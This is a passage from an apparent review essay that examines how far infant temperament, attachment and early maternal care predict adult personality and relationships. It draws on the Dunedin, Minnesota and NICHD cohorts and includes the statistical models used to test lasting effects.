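Some of the later links are still substantial. Timid toddlers have about six times the usual risk of social anxiety, and high-reactive infants differ on average from others in brain structure and function about two decades later. But even with a sixfold risk, most timid toddlers may not develop social anxiety. If 5% of other children developed it, 30% of the timid ones would.

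Kagan thought that infant temperaments originate in a child's biology. He concluded that they limit what children become but "do not guarantee a particular personality". He compared a life to the game of Twenty Questions, in which each answer rules out many possibilities but leaves many others open. A high-reactive baby is unlikely to grow into a daredevil, but she could become a shy scientist or a careful nurse.

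### Dunedin's three-year-olds

The psychiatrists Thomas and Chess had already tried to follow temperament into adult life. They grouped most of their 141 children as easy, difficult or slow to warm up. Caspi notes that these profiles were fairly stable in the short run but did not predict well how particular groups would turn out as adults.

*Children's Behavioral Styles at Age 3 Are Linked to Their Adult Personality* (Caspi, Harrington and colleagues, 2003) used a much larger sample. The Dunedin study enrolled 1,037 children, 91% of those born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in one year. At age three, each child spent 90 minutes doing tests with an examiner who knew nothing about the child's past behaviour. The examiner then rated the child on 22 characteristics, and the researchers used the ratings to sort the children into five types. Of those still alive at age 26, 96% took part again. They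 described themselves, and most also had a friend, partner or relative describe them.

| Type at age 3 | Share of children | Typical description at 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted | 40% | Close to the average |
| Confident | 28% | Outgoing, unconventional, keen to lead |
| Reserved | 15% | Unassertive, introverted |
| Undercontrolled (impulsive, restless, irritable) | 10% | Easily upset, mistrustful, unreliable |
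| Inhibited (fearful, easily upset by the examiner) | 8% | Cautious, unassertive, taking little pleasure in life |

It is impressive that a child's behavior during an hour and a half with a stranger predicts anything about the adult 23 years later. The differences between the groups also did not fade in early adulthood. The team compared 65 group averages at ages 18 and 26, and 58 of them had changed by no more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

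The differences are small, however. People who knew the undercontrolled children as adults rated them about a third of a standard deviation below average in agreeableness and in conscientiousness. If their scores were spread like everyone else's, about 36 in 100 of them were more conscientious than the average adult in the study. The other groups were mostly closer to the average. Based on the published test statistics, the link between a child's type and the Big Five ratings across the whole sample was equivalent to a correlation of about .10 to .16. The true link is probably stronger, because a single session is a noisy measure and sorting children into five types discards information.

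The Dunedin findings closest to moral character concern self-control, and none of them measures honesty. Caspi, Henry and colleagues (1995), in *Temperamental Origins of Child and Adolescent Behavior Problems*, followed 976 of the children from age three to fifteen. An early lack of control was more strongly related to later problems such as aggression and rule-breaking than to anxiety or low mood. In questionnaires at 26, the confident and undercontrolled groups rated themselves lowest on self-control, and the undercontrolled group rated itself highest on willingness to hurt others, but the researchers report both results only as trends. There is clearer evidence from other people, who described the undercontrolled children as less conscientious adults.

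Caspi, Harrington and their colleagues go too far when they conclude that such continuity is the strongest argument for intervening early. Because the links are so weak, a programme that selected impulsive three-year-olds would include many who would have grown into reliable adults without it. A stable trait may also be hard to change even at three, so only a trial could show whether the programme did any good.

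### Half a century and more

A few studies have followed people for most of their lives. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) reviews several of them and adds the longest one.

| Participants | Age at first rating | Age at last rating | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaiian schoolchildren | 6 to 12 | About 40 years later | .00 to .29 |
| Young children | 5 to 7 | 55 to 62 | .16 to .38 |
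| Scottish schoolchildren | 14 | 77 | None significantly above zero |
| Harvard graduates | 22 | 67 | .19 to .38 |
| Middle-aged men | Middle age | 77 | .28 to .74 |

The Hawaiian figures vary by trait. Teachers' ratings of children's extraversion and conscientiousness correlated at .29 and .25 with the children's self-ratings four decades later. For neuroticism the correlation was zero, perhaps partly because it is hard for a teacher to see that a quiet child is anxious. For agreeableness it was .08, but it rose to .19 when interviewers rated the adults instead.

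In about 1950, teachers in Scotland rated 1,208 fourteen-year-olds on self-confidence, perseverance, stability of moods, conscientiousness, originality and desire to excel. Some 63 years later, Harris and colleagues got 174 of them to rate themselves on the same six characteristics and to ask someone who knew them well to rate them too. No characteristic showed a significant positive correlation between the two ages, and neither did a combined score for dependability. The largest correlation was .12, for stability of moods.

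This is weaker evidence of change than it looks. Each rating was a single mark on a five-point scale, and even at 77 the participants and the people who knew them agreed only moderately, with correlations from .26 to .48. The volunteers had also been brighter and more dependable than their classmates, and correlations are usually lower in a narrower range of people. Because there were so few volunteers, the margin of error around .12 runs from −.03 to .27, so the true correlation could be as large as the Hawaiian one for conscientiousness.

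Harris and colleagues also used a statistical model to combine the two ratings made at 77 and adjust for each group of raters' scoring habits. It estimated stability at .26 for moods and .22 for conscientiousness, but only the figure for moods was statistically significant. The model relies on strong assumptions that tend to favour finding stability. A few of the differences between fourteen-year-olds seem to last into old age, but only weakly.

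Small yearly changes can add up to a low correlation over sixty years. Replication Index's *Personality Over Time* (2021) describes early data with an estimated one-year stability of .96. If people kept changing at that rate, the correlation would be about .65 after ten years and below .10 after 63. But this drift probably has a limit. Anusic and Schimmack estimated that about 70% of the reliable differences between people belong to a lasting component, in which case the correlation would level off well above zero. The studies that began in adulthood fit this pattern better than the Scottish study does.

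### What could keep a trait in place

Even very high stability in personality would not show that early experience had fixed anything, because at least three other things can produce stability. One is the method of measurement. If a mother describes her son at three and again at thirteen, part of the correlation between her descriptions reflects her own outlook, which may have changed less than he has. Caspi, Harrington and colleagues avoided this problem by using different observers at ages three and 26.

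Different observers can still share a bias. In Scotland, teachers tended to rate more intelligent children as more dependable, and their ratings correlated at .39 with the children's scores on an IQ test. Childhood IQ also correlated at .23 with other people's ratings of the participants' dependability at age 77. A researcher could therefore mistake lasting differences in intelligence for lasting differences in character.

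A trait can also last because a child's surroundings stay the same, and as the Clarkes point out, most children's care changes little. Children also provoke reactions that reinforce their traits. In Dunedin, according to Science News, undercontrolled children met with hostility from parents, teachers and other children, and this rejection gave them fewer chances to learn self-control. Inhibited children avoided new situations, so they got little practice at making friends or leading a group. Adults can also choose jobs and partners that suit them. If such reactions and choices maintain a trait, then how people treated a thirteen-year-old the year before affects her impulsiveness as much as anything that happened when she was two.

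Genes are the third possibility, which Briley and Tucker-Drob tested with data from twins and other siblings. If one twin's score at five predicts the other's score at ten better in identical twins than in fraternal twins, genetic differences probably help keep the trait stable. They used such comparisons to divide the stability at each age into a genetic and an environmental part. The genetic part was roughly constant throughout life, at about .36. The environmental part rose from close to zero in early childhood to about .17 at fifteen and .25 at thirty.

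This fits poorly with infant determinism. If differences in treatment in the first years had lasting effects on personality, the environment should account for a sizeable part of its stability from early on. Instead, almost all the stability in young children is associated with genetic differences, and the environment adds to it mainly later. Early care may still matter. If a baby's inherited temperament affects how her parents treat her, this method counts the results of that treatment as genetic. It would also miss an effect of early care that first appeared in adulthood.

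The same result bears on an older dispute about why personality is more stable in adults than in children. The psychologists McCrae and Costa compare personality to height. Growth spurts keep changing how teenagers rank by height until nearly everyone has finished growing, and genes largely determine the final ranking. Roberts and others put more weight on settling into work and relationships. Briley and Tucker-Drob's figures fit Roberts's view better, because the environmental contribution to stability is the one that grows with age.

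Environmental influences on personality appear to last longer at sixty than at fifteen. With measurement error removed, the environmental differences between fifteen-year-olds had an estimated correlation of only .52 with those between the same people five and a half years later. At sixty, the estimated correlation was .88.

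## Whether attachment in infancy persists

If early care has lasting effects, they are more likely to appear in attachment security than in the Big Five, because a baby's confidence that her mother will come when she cries should depend on what her mother has done so far. Psychologists have a standard test of attachment for one-year-olds and a standard interview for adults, and several teams have given both to the same people about twenty years apart. Across these studies, the two results match slightly more often than they would by chance. The best-known evidence for a strong match comes from a small sample, and the match in the largest sample is weak.

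### Tests for infants and for adults

The test for infants is the Strange Situation, which Mary Ainsworth and her colleagues devised in the 1960s. It has eight short episodes, during which the mother leaves and returns twice. At first the baby, who is about twelve months old, plays with toys near her mother. A stranger then comes in, talks to the mother and approaches the baby. The first time the mother leaves, the baby stays with the stranger. The second time, the baby is alone until the stranger comes back and tries to comfort her, and then the mother returns. The researchers cut a separation short if the baby becomes very upset.

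Coders focus on the two reunions and put each pair into one of four classes. The percentages in the table come from *Infant and preschool attachment, continuity and relationship to caregiving sensitivity* (McIntosh, Opie and colleagues, 2023), a study of 314 parent-infant pairs in Australia. The last column gives the adult class that attachment researchers regard as the counterpart of each infant class.

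| Infant class | What the baby does when the parent returns | Share at age one | Adult counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | Greets the parent or takes comfort, then plays | 59% | Secure: gives a coherent account of childhood, good or bad |
| Avoidant | Ignores the parent and attends to the toys | 15% | Dismissing: idealises or plays down the parents, recalls little |
| Resistant | Seeks contact but fights it, and stays upset | 9% | Preoccupied: still angry with the parents or entangled with them |
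| Disorganised | Freezes, looks afraid or makes contradictory movements | 17% | Unresolved: still caught up in a loss or in abuse |

Many studies merge the last three classes into one, "insecure".

The adult classes come from the Adult Attachment Interview. According to *Trauma and loss in the Adult Attachment Interview*, Mary Main and her students Carol George and Nancy Kaplan developed it in Berkeley in the early 1980s for the parents of children they were studying. The interviewer asks for five adjectives that describe the relationship with each parent, then asks about separations, rejection and deaths in the family. Coders pay more attention to how people talk about their childhoods than to how happy those childhoods were. Someone who calls his mother loving but can't remember one loving thing she did may count as dismissing, while someone who describes a cruel father clearly and calmly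 may count as secure.

Social psychologists mostly use questionnaires instead. Adults rate how far they agree with statements about their close relationships, usually with romantic partners, and receive two scores, one for anxiety about being abandoned and one for discomfort with closeness.

These methods measure different things, so their results may not agree. The Strange Situation records how a baby behaves towards one person, the interview records how an adult talks about the past, and the questionnaires record what adults believe about themselves. Interview and questionnaire results correlate only weakly even when the same adults do both, so it would be surprising if either closely matched the results of a test from two decades earlier.

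The interview is also a poor guide to what happened in infancy. Some adults describe harsh childhoods so coherently that coders class them as secure. *Earned-Secure Attachment Status in Retrospect and Prospect* compared these adults' accounts with observations from the Minnesota study. They were no more likely than other secure adults to have been insecure infants, and observers had seen their mothers give some of the most supportive parenting in the sample. Researchers used to assume that these people had been insecure babies who overcame a bad start.

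Researchers who follow children over many years usually have to switch tests. In the Greek adoption study behind *Mentalizing and Attachment From Infancy to Young Adulthood*, participants were assessed with the Strange Situation at one, a story completion task at four, a child interview at thirteen and an adult interview at twenty-four. Someone's result may therefore change because their attachment has changed or because the test is different.

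### What could carry attachment forward

Bowlby proposed that a child forms expectations about how others will treat her, which he called internal working models. These are supposed to connect a baby's behaviour in the playroom with her answers in the interview as an adult. A baby whose mother usually turns away from crying learns to hide her distress, while one whose mother responds unpredictably cries louder and for longer. In Bowlby's account, the child later applies the same expectations to teachers, friends and partners.

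Opie and colleagues describe one form such a model can take, a "secure base script". Someone runs into trouble and signals for help, another person provides it, the help works, and both return to what they were doing. Researchers test for the script by asking people to tell stories from lists of words that suggest it, then checking whether help arrives and solves the problem.

If Bowlby is right, attachment should usually last, because a child's expectations of other people tend to confirm themselves, but it should change if people contradict those expectations for long enough. No one can directly observe these expectations, which Bowlby called a working model, in a one-year-old. If a person's attachment class differs between infancy and adulthood, her working model may have changed, it may never have governed both her infant and adult behaviour, or one of the tests may have misclassified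 her.

### The two main cohorts

Most of the evidence on whether early attachment matters in adult life comes from two American studies. The Minnesota study of mothers in poverty began with 267 pregnant women recruited from public clinics in Minneapolis in the mid-1970s. The team used the Strange Situation when the children were 12 and 18 months old, and the adult interview when they were 19 and 26. The sample is small, and many of the families had unstable lives.

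The National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD) began its Study of Early Child Care and Youth Development in 1991, mainly to find out how day care affects children. It recruited 1,364 families soon after a child's birth, at ten sites across the United States. The children went through the Strange Situation at 15 months, and researchers observed their attachment again at two and three. According to *The Adult Attachment Interview* (2014), 857 of them took the interview at 18, the largest longitudinal sample of its kind. These families were more varied than those in Minnesota, but the study excluded mothers under eighteen and mothers who spoke no English, so it includes fewer of the hardest childhoods.

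### Fifty people after twenty years

The best-known evidence for persistence comes from outside both cohorts. Waters, Merrick and colleagues (2000), in *Attachment security in infancy and early adulthood*, followed up 50 of 60 white, middle-class Americans who had been through the Strange Situation at twelve months. Twenty years later, interviewers who did not know the infant results gave them the adult interview. With only two classes, secure and insecure, 72% of the 50 were in the same class both times.

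Chance alone would have produced agreement for about half of the 50 people. The observed agreement of 72% is 22 points above that, out of a possible 50 points, so Cohen's kappa is .44. This is a strong result for two different tests given twenty years apart, but it is imprecise. With 50 people, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about .2 to .7.

The same issue of *Child Development* carried other studies of this question. Hamilton found 77% agreement among only 30 teenagers. Weinfield, Sroufe and Egeland found no significant continuity among 57 members of the Minnesota cohort, many of whom had moved from security to insecurity by 19. Michael Lewis and two colleagues followed 84 children from age one to eighteen and also found no significant continuity.

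A single modest effect could have produced all of these results, even though they look contradictory. If the true kappa were .20, the kappas found in studies of 50 people would typically range from slightly below zero to nearly .5.

### Larger samples and pooled results

Groh, Roisman and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of Attachment Security from Infancy to Late Adolescence*, used the NICHD cohort to get a more precise answer. Booth-LaForce and Roisman's *The Adult Attachment Interview*, the volume that contains their chapter, describes the outcome as "weak but statistically significant stability". In a sample of about 850, a correlation of only .07 would be statistically significant, so significance alone does not show that attachment is strongly stable. The study is the best single test of whether infant attachment lasts into early adulthood, because its sample is about seventeen times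 the size of Waters's and did not consist of families in crisis.

A higher figure, .39, appears often in the literature. It comes from a meta-analysis by Pinquart, Feußner and Ahnert (2013), who combined 127 papers covering more than 21,000 attachments, each measured twice, at intervals from half a month to 29 years. The figure is an average over all those intervals, so it does not describe the link between infancy and adulthood. Stability was higher over intervals of less than two years than over intervals of more than five, and they found no significant stability over intervals longer than fifteen years. Relatively few studies have lasted that long, so this does not prove that the correlation is zero, and the later NICHD result suggests that it is slightly above zero. The pooled figures were also higher when children were at least six at the first measurement (*Early childhood attachment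 stability to mothers, fathers, and both parents*, 2024).

Attachment is only modestly stable even within early childhood. Opie, McIntosh and colleagues (2021), in *Early childhood attachment stability and change*, pooled 63 studies that used the Strange Situation, or a version of it for older children, at least twice before school age or soon after. The correlation between assessments was .28 when children were classified only as secure or insecure, and kappa was .23 when all four attachment classes were kept separate.

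McIntosh and her colleagues report that, in the pooled data, 65% of secure infants were also secure by the preschool years. Among insecure infants, 37% of those who were avoidant or disorganised had become secure, as had 44% of those who were resistant. A child who was secure at one was therefore more likely to be secure at four or five than a child who was not (about 65% compared with roughly 40%). But about a third of secure infants lost their security within a few years, before they had anything like an adult character.

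A 2024 study of 143 two-parent families in the Montreal area, most of them comfortably off, found no stability in children's attachment to mothers, to fathers or to both parents together between 15 and 45 months. Sample size is unlikely to explain this result, because if the true correlation were .31, the pooled figure for infancy to preschool age, a study of 143 families would detect it about 97 times in 100. The coders used a different scoring system at the later age, which could account for some of the mismatch.

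Attachment is steadier among teenagers. Allen, McElhaney and colleagues (2004), in *Stability and Change in Attachment Security Across Adolescence*, gave the adult attachment interview to the same young people at 16 and 18 and found substantial stability. They used one instrument over only two years, so the comparison with infancy is not fair. Still, the finding fits the pattern for personality, where people's rankings relative to one another become more stable as they grow up.

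### Why the early figures were higher

Small studies can exaggerate an effect even if every team works honestly. Suppose the true correlation is .20 and many teams each study 50 people. A correlation has to reach about .28 to be statistically significant, and only about 28% of the teams will find one that high. If journals publish only those results, the published correlations will average about .36. With 850 people in each study, nearly every team would get a significant result, and the published average would stay close to .20.

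Publication bias seems to have inflated estimates of how stable attachment is. In the 2021 meta-analysis, smaller studies tended to report higher stability, which Opie and her co-authors took as evidence that significant findings were more likely to be published. Small teams may instead have measured attachment more carefully or chosen more settled families. But estimates have also fallen as data accumulated. Fraley's 2002 meta-analysis put the correlation between attachment at twelve months and at six years at .67, more than double the later figure for infancy to preschool or school entry.

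Pinquart and colleagues found that attachment was more stable in ordinary middle-class samples than in families at risk, where secure children were less likely to stay secure, while insecure children mostly stayed insecure. This difference may explain part of the gap in stability between Waters's 50 people and the Minnesota cohort, but it can't explain all of it, because the NICHD sample was not especially deprived and still showed little stability.

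### How much is measurement error

Defenders of persistence can fairly argue that all these figures are too low because the tests are imprecise. In the Australian study, two trained coders who watched the same film agreed 87% of the time on whether an infant was secure (a kappa of .73). If coding is about that reliable at both ages, the usual correction for measurement error raises a correlation of .28 to about .38.

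Sorting people into two classes also loses information. Booth-LaForce and Roisman's volume reports that adults differ in attachment by degree and do not fall into distinct types. If the same is true of infants, and researchers are cutting a continuous scale in half, a correlation of .28 between the halves would correspond to about .43 between the underlying scores. (This is the median-split formula in reverse.)

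A more serious difficulty is that when researchers repeated the Strange Situation within infancy, before the children were about twenty months old, the two results correlated at only .32. Either security changes a good deal in a few months, or a single session of twenty-odd minutes is a poor sample of a relationship. If the second explanation is right, attachment could be much more durable than it looks, since the correlation between infancy and preschool age (.31) is hardly lower than the correlation within infancy.

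Measuring attachment several times at each age and combining the results can show whether noise in the infant test is hiding a strong link with the adult interview. The NICHD team had several observations from the first three years, and Groh and her colleagues analysed security both as categories and as a continuous score. They still found only weak stability. A strong hidden link is therefore unlikely, though infant attachment could be linked to some aspect of adult attachment that the interview misses.

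### When change counts as evidence

Attachment theorists regard all this change as compatible with their theory. Opie and colleagues list the idea that attachment never changes among common misconceptions about their field, and write that childhood attachments are "by no means fixed". By Bowlby's reasoning, a secure baby whose mother dies or whose parents divorce should sometimes become an insecure adult. Sroufe describes both continuity and change as following regular principles.

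Waters and colleagues tested this with five kinds of event: the loss of a parent, divorce, life-threatening illness, a parent's psychiatric disorder, and abuse within the family. Of the 18 people whose mothers had reported at least one, 8 changed class. Of the other 32, 7 did. (That makes 15 changes, one more than the 72% figure implies.) They reported the difference as significant at the .05 level, but a standard two-sided test on these counts gives a p-value of about .09. A one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction, gives a p-value just below .05. The team had predicted the direction, so a one-sided test is defensible, but classifying one person differently could have made the result non-significant. Nearly half of those who changed had no such event on record.

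If both stability and change in attachment support the theory, no result could count against it. This problem gets worse when researchers look for the causes of change after the fact. A team that tests twenty unrelated stresses against changes in attachment, using the usual 5% threshold, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" link by luck.

However, the theory does rule out some results, such as children becoming more secure as their parents become less sensitive. McIntosh and her colleagues saw about 160 of their pairs again when the children were four, and found the pattern Bowlby would have expected. Children who lost their security tended to have mothers who had become less sensitive, and children who gained it tended to have mothers who had become more sensitive. This is better evidence than a count of divorces, because the researchers observed the care itself. But it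 does not show which change came first, since a child who becomes harder to comfort may also make her mother less patient.

Attachment theory also predicts that people whose care stays steady will keep their attachment class more often than others. In Waters's sample, 25 of the 32 people without a recorded event kept theirs. The Montreal families fit the prediction less well. Most were prosperous, and all were still together at the first visit, yet the children's attachment at 15 months did not predict their attachment two and a half years later. The study also found that children who stayed secure with both parents had parents with higher levels of well-being, so an attachment theorist could say that less visible changes at home explain the result. Such explanations make the theory harder to test unless researchers measure those changes beforehand and predict which children they will affect.

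Even a perfect match between life events and changes in attachment would not settle the dispute about early experience, because Michael Lewis's view predicts the same match. If people adapt to their present circumstances, a divorce or a kinder mother will change their attachment whether or not they carry anything over from infancy. To tell Lewis's view from Bowlby's, researchers would have to compare people who had the same later care but different attachment as infants. If infant attachment did not help predict adult attachment in that comparison, that would be strong evidence against Bowlby's theory. If it did help, researchers would still need twin studies to rule out genes as the reason.

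*Attachment discontinuity in a high-risk sample* comes closer to this comparison than most studies. It followed 133 members of the Minnesota cohort through infancy, late adolescence and adulthood, and found that changes in their attachment corresponded to the stresses and supports in their lives. People who had been secure as infants but not as adults had worse relationships than people who were secure at both ages, including those who had been insecure as teenagers. Security in infancy was evidently not enough to protect people who later lost it. But good relationships may be partly a cause of adult security rather than a result of it, because a good marriage can make an adult secure.

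## Whether the effect of early care lasts or fades

Infant attachment predicts adult attachment poorly, but early care could still have a small effect that never disappears. To test this, psychologists correlate early care with the same kind of outcome at many ages, such as how well someone gets on with other people at six, sixteen and thirty, and check whether the correlation shrinks towards zero. In the two main American cohorts it mostly doesn't, though it is much less clear that early care causes the lasting correlation.

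### Two models in one equation

The revisionist model and the enduring-effects model agree that early care affects young children, and that children who do well at one age tend to do well at the next. They disagree about whether early care also has a direct effect later in life. Suppose attentive care at two helped Nora get on with other children at five. In the revisionist model, this helps her make friends at eight, which helps her again at twelve, but the effect shrinks at each step because so much else happens to her. In the enduring-effects model, the early care also affects her directly at eight, at twelve and at thirty, perhaps through expectations of other people that she formed as a toddler and never lost.

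Both models fit into one equation. If all scores are on a standard scale, then

next outcome = c × current outcome + b × early care + new influences

Here c is the stability of the outcome, b is the continuing direct effect of early care, and the new influences have nothing to do with early care. Now correlate both sides with early care. Early care correlates perfectly with itself and not at all with the new influences, so if r is the outcome's current correlation with early care,

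next r = c × r + b

The revisionist model sets b to zero. The table shows what happens to a correlation that starts at .20.

| Assessment | c = .5, b = 0 | c = .9, b = 0 | c = .5, b = .10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .20 | .20 |
| 2 | .10 | .18 | .20 |
| 3 | .05 | .16 | .20 |
| 4 | .025 | .15 | .20 |

In the last column, the correlation loses .10 at each step and gains .10 back, so it stays at .20. Whatever its starting point, the correlation settles where the loss equals the gain, at r = b/(1 − c). If it had started at .40, it would have fallen to .30, .25 and .225 and levelled off at .20, so a falling correlation is compatible with an enduring effect.

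In the middle column, early care has no continuing effect, yet the correlation is still .15 at the fourth assessment and about .08 at the tenth. When an outcome is very stable, as school test scores are, a fading effect can look permanent for a long time.

A continuing effect (b) of a given size matters more when stability (c) is higher. When c is .8, a b of only .06 keeps the correlation at .30, but when c is .3, a b of .12 keeps it at just .17.

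### Why one long-term correlation cannot decide

Suppose a study finds that early care correlates at .10 with kindness at thirty. The correlation might have been .10 since childhood, or it might have dropped from .40 at five to .20 at fifteen and still be falling toward zero. A researcher who measured kindness only at thirty can't tell which happened.

Even two measurements of the outcome may not be enough to tell the models apart. A drop in the correlation from .40 to .30 fits a revisionist model in which the outcome's stability between assessments (c) is .75. It also fits an enduring-effects model in which c is .5 and early care adds a direct effect (b) of .10 each time. At the third assessment the models predict .225 and .25, which only a very large study could distinguish. By the tenth they predict .03 and .20. This is why Raby and colleagues insist on at least three assessments of the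 outcome, which also allow researchers to estimate c from the data.

A more basic difficulty is that b reflects anything that accompanies early care and keeps affecting the child. Fraley and Roberts (2005) include such "developmental constancies" in a general mathematical model of how people stay the same and change. A lasting mental picture of one's mother would be a constancy, but so would a poor neighbourhood or a set of genes. If sensitive mothers tend to live in better neighbourhoods, and a better neighbourhood helps a child every year, b will be above zero even if sensitivity has no effect.

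### Early attachment as a prototype

The enduring-effects model grew partly out of a similar idea about attachment, the prototype view. In this view, a child keeps her earliest expectations of other people underneath the ones she forms later, and the early ones still influence her. The revisionist view is that new experiences overwrite those early expectations. In *Attachment Stability From Infancy to Adulthood*, Fraley (2002) expressed both views as equations and compared them with pooled results from longitudinal studies. He concluded that attachment was moderately stable over the first nineteen years and that the prototype equations described the pattern better.

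Later, larger studies found much less stability than his pooled estimates suggested, which weakens his conclusion that attachment is moderately stable. The prototype view could still be right, because a correlation can level off at any value. But if it levels off near zero, the result is hard to distinguish from no lasting influence, and it matters less which view is right.

*An empirical test of prototype and revisionist models of attachment stability*, a newer study, followed 157 children for six years from about age eleven and measured their attachment five times, using both questionnaires and stories. It found that the prototype model fitted both kinds of data best. This suggests that something steady underlies teenagers' attachment, but it can't show that it dates from infancy, because a prototype formed at age nine would produce the same pattern.

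### Maternal sensitivity and life at 32

Fraley, Roisman and Haltigan (2013), in *The legacy of early experiences in development*, applied the two models to care itself. They used the NICHD cohort, in which observers had rated mothers' sensitivity during the first three years, and followed the children's social competence and academic skills to age fifteen. Sensitivity's correlation averaged .27 with social competence and .44 with academic skills. The enduring-effects model fitted better in both areas, and the social result held when they controlled for the child's sex and ethnicity and the mother's education and social position.

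Raby, Roisman and colleagues (2015), in *The Enduring Predictive Significance of Early Maternal Sensitivity*, repeated the test with 243 members of the Minnesota cohort and extended it to age 32. Observers had watched the mothers feed their babies at three and six months. They watched again when the children were two and three and a half, as the mothers helped them with puzzles that grew too hard for a child to solve alone. Teachers later ranked everyone in the child's class on social competence. At 23 and 32, participants were interviewed about their romantic relationships, and coders gave high scores for trust, mutual care, loyalty and honesty. These adult scores are closer to moral character than most outcomes in this field, though people also scored higher simply for having kept a relationship going. The academic outcomes were school test scores and the level of education reached in adulthood.

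The average correlation with early sensitivity was .17 for social competence and .35 for academic competence. The table compares the correlation at each age with the one expected from a pure chain, in which early sensitivity affects later competence only through competence at the previous age. The expected correlation is the first correlation multiplied by the stability of competence at every later step.

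| Age or school year | Social, observed | Social, pure chain | Academic, observed | Academic, pure chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | .16 | .16 | – | – |
| Grade 1 | .26 | .07 | .41 | .41 |
| Grade 3 | .20 | .02 | .38 | .34 |
| Grade 6 | .21 | .01 | .38 | .29 |
| Age 16 | .14 | .00 | .42 | .20 |
| Age 23 | .07 | .00 | .24 | .09 |
| Age 32 | .16 | .00 | .30 | .05 |

The observed correlations don't follow the chain. In the formal comparison, the enduring-effects model fitted much better for both social competence (continuing effect b = .12) and academic competence (b = .06). Raby and colleagues conclude that these results, together with those from the NICHD cohort, are incompatible with a purely revisionist account.

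### How a single push can look like a continuing effect

That conclusion is too strong, because the pure chain also underestimates how closely social competence at one age is related to social competence at later ages. Multiplying the steps from kindergarten to third grade predicts a correlation of .12 between the rankings at those two ages, but the actual correlation was .41. From kindergarten to age 32, the chain predicts a correlation of almost zero, but the actual correlation was .21.

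Measurement error is a likely reason, since a different teacher ranks the child each year and the teachers' errors make competence look less stable than it is.

Noise in the rankings can make a one-time effect of early care look like a continuing one. Suppose sensitive mothering improves children's social competence before age five, and their true competence never changes afterwards. If noise lowers the correlation between successive rankings to .45, early care will still correlate equally with every ranking, say at .17. A researcher who fits the simple equation to these data will find a continuing effect of about .10, although there is none. The .12 found in the Minnesota data is only slightly larger.

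To address this, Raby and his colleagues let each score depend on the previous two scores instead of only the last one. The model then fitted far better, and the continuing social effect fell from .12 to .09 and the academic effect from .06 to .05. Both remained statistically significant, but using two scores removes only some of the problem.

If early care shifted a stable disposition once, that would still be a lasting effect. It would work differently from the process the enduring-effects model describes, and there would be no reason to look for a mechanism that keeps acting on adults.

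### The mother's education

A bigger problem for the social result is that sensitive mothers differ from other mothers in many ways. In the Minnesota cohort, mothers' sensitivity correlated at .45 with their years of schooling. When the researchers controlled for the mother's education and occupational status and the child's sex and ethnicity, the continuing effect of sensitivity on social competence fell from .12 to .04 and was no longer statistically significant. The mother's education had its own continuing effect of .13. It also correlated more strongly than early sensitivity with teachers' rankings at age sixteen (.31 versus .14).

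Children of better-educated mothers tended to do better socially throughout the study, and this may account for most of the apparent effect of sensitivity. A mother's years of schooling probably don't affect her son's marriage by themselves. They may stand in for income, the neighbourhood, the schools he went to or the genes he inherited.

Sensitivity may still have a lasting effect on social life despite this result. The margin of error around .04 runs from about −.02 to .10, so the true figure could be zero or nearly as high as the original estimate. The sensitivity score was also fairly noisy, with a reliability of .67. Controlling for something measured more precisely, such as years of schooling, can therefore make the effect of sensitivity look smaller than it is. In the larger NICHD cohort, the link between sensitivity and social outcomes remained after the same controls.

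The academic effect persisted in Minnesota too, at .04, though it was only narrowly significant once the model also included the last two scores (p = .047). Raby and his colleagues suggest that sensitivity predicts school success better than social success because many of the interactions observers rated involved mothers helping a child solve problems. This is plausible, and it means that the most durable finding about early sensitivity concerns school success, which is not a close measure of character.

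Later care is another possible explanation. The Minnesota team did not rate mothers' sensitivity regularly after early childhood, so Raby and his colleagues could not test it. They point out that adding later sensitivity to the NICHD models made the fit worse, and that few 32-year-olds still depend on their mothers' sensitivity. But a worse fit doesn't show that later care has no effect, and care at ten could have lasting effects too. *On the Broader Significance of Maternal Sensitivity* found that later sensitivity seems to matter about as much as early sensitivity. Neither study can rule out genes as an explanation, since the mothers were raising their biological children.

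### How much people change while the correlation lasts

An enduring effect in this sense is a correlation that persists across a group, and individuals can change a great deal while it stays the same. In the Minnesota study, a child's social ranking in kindergarten correlated at only .21 with the quality of her romantic relationships at 32, and most children had moved well up or down relative to the others. The correlation between early sensitivity and those relationships was slightly weaker, at .16, so a child with above-median early care had about a 55% chance of above-median relationships at 32. For early sensitivity and education, the correlation was .30 and the equivalent chance was about 60%.

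Even if no one disputed that the effect endures, that would not be evidence that it is irreversible. If b comes from expectations that Nora formed at two, therapy at thirty might change those expectations, and b would then shrink for her.

### Early abuse and neglect

Harsher experiences might have a clearer lasting effect than differences in sensitivity. Raby and colleagues tested this with the Minnesota families by counting physical abuse, sexual abuse and neglect from birth to five, using observations, interviews and child protection records from the time. They fitted the same kind of model to social and academic competence up to the early thirties. Early maltreatment had an average correlation of −.26 with social competence and −.32 with academic competence, and neither association showed any sign of fading with age.

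For social competence, the continuing effect of early maltreatment became smaller as they added controls, but it did not disappear.

| What the model includes | Continuing effect on social competence |
|---|---|
| Early maltreatment only | −.16 |
| Plus maltreatment between 6 and 17 | −.14 |
| Plus family background, the child's sex and early sensitivity | −.10 |
| Plus dependence on the last two scores | −.07 |

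The final figure is statistically significant (p = .03). It is some of the best evidence that bad early experience has a lasting link with adult relationships, because the researchers controlled for later maltreatment. Later maltreatment is a serious rival explanation, since it correlated at .50 with early maltreatment.

The same model counts against the idea that the first five years matter most. Maltreatment after five had a continuing effect of −.15 on social competence, twice that of maltreatment before five. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the model included effects of later maltreatment only on outcomes from sixteen onwards, which were closer in time to the later maltreatment than to the earlier. Still, if early maltreatment were uniquely harmful, we would expect its effect to be the larger of the two.

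For academic competence, the continuing effect of early maltreatment was no longer significant after the controls. Early sensitivity had no significant continuing effect in either area once the model included maltreatment, though its academic effect had survived in 2015. Raby and his colleagues suggest that sensitivity may have predicted achievement because insensitive mothers were more often abusive or neglectful. If so, the earlier result may have reflected the difference between average and excellent care less than whether a child was safe.

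### Adult attachment at about thirty

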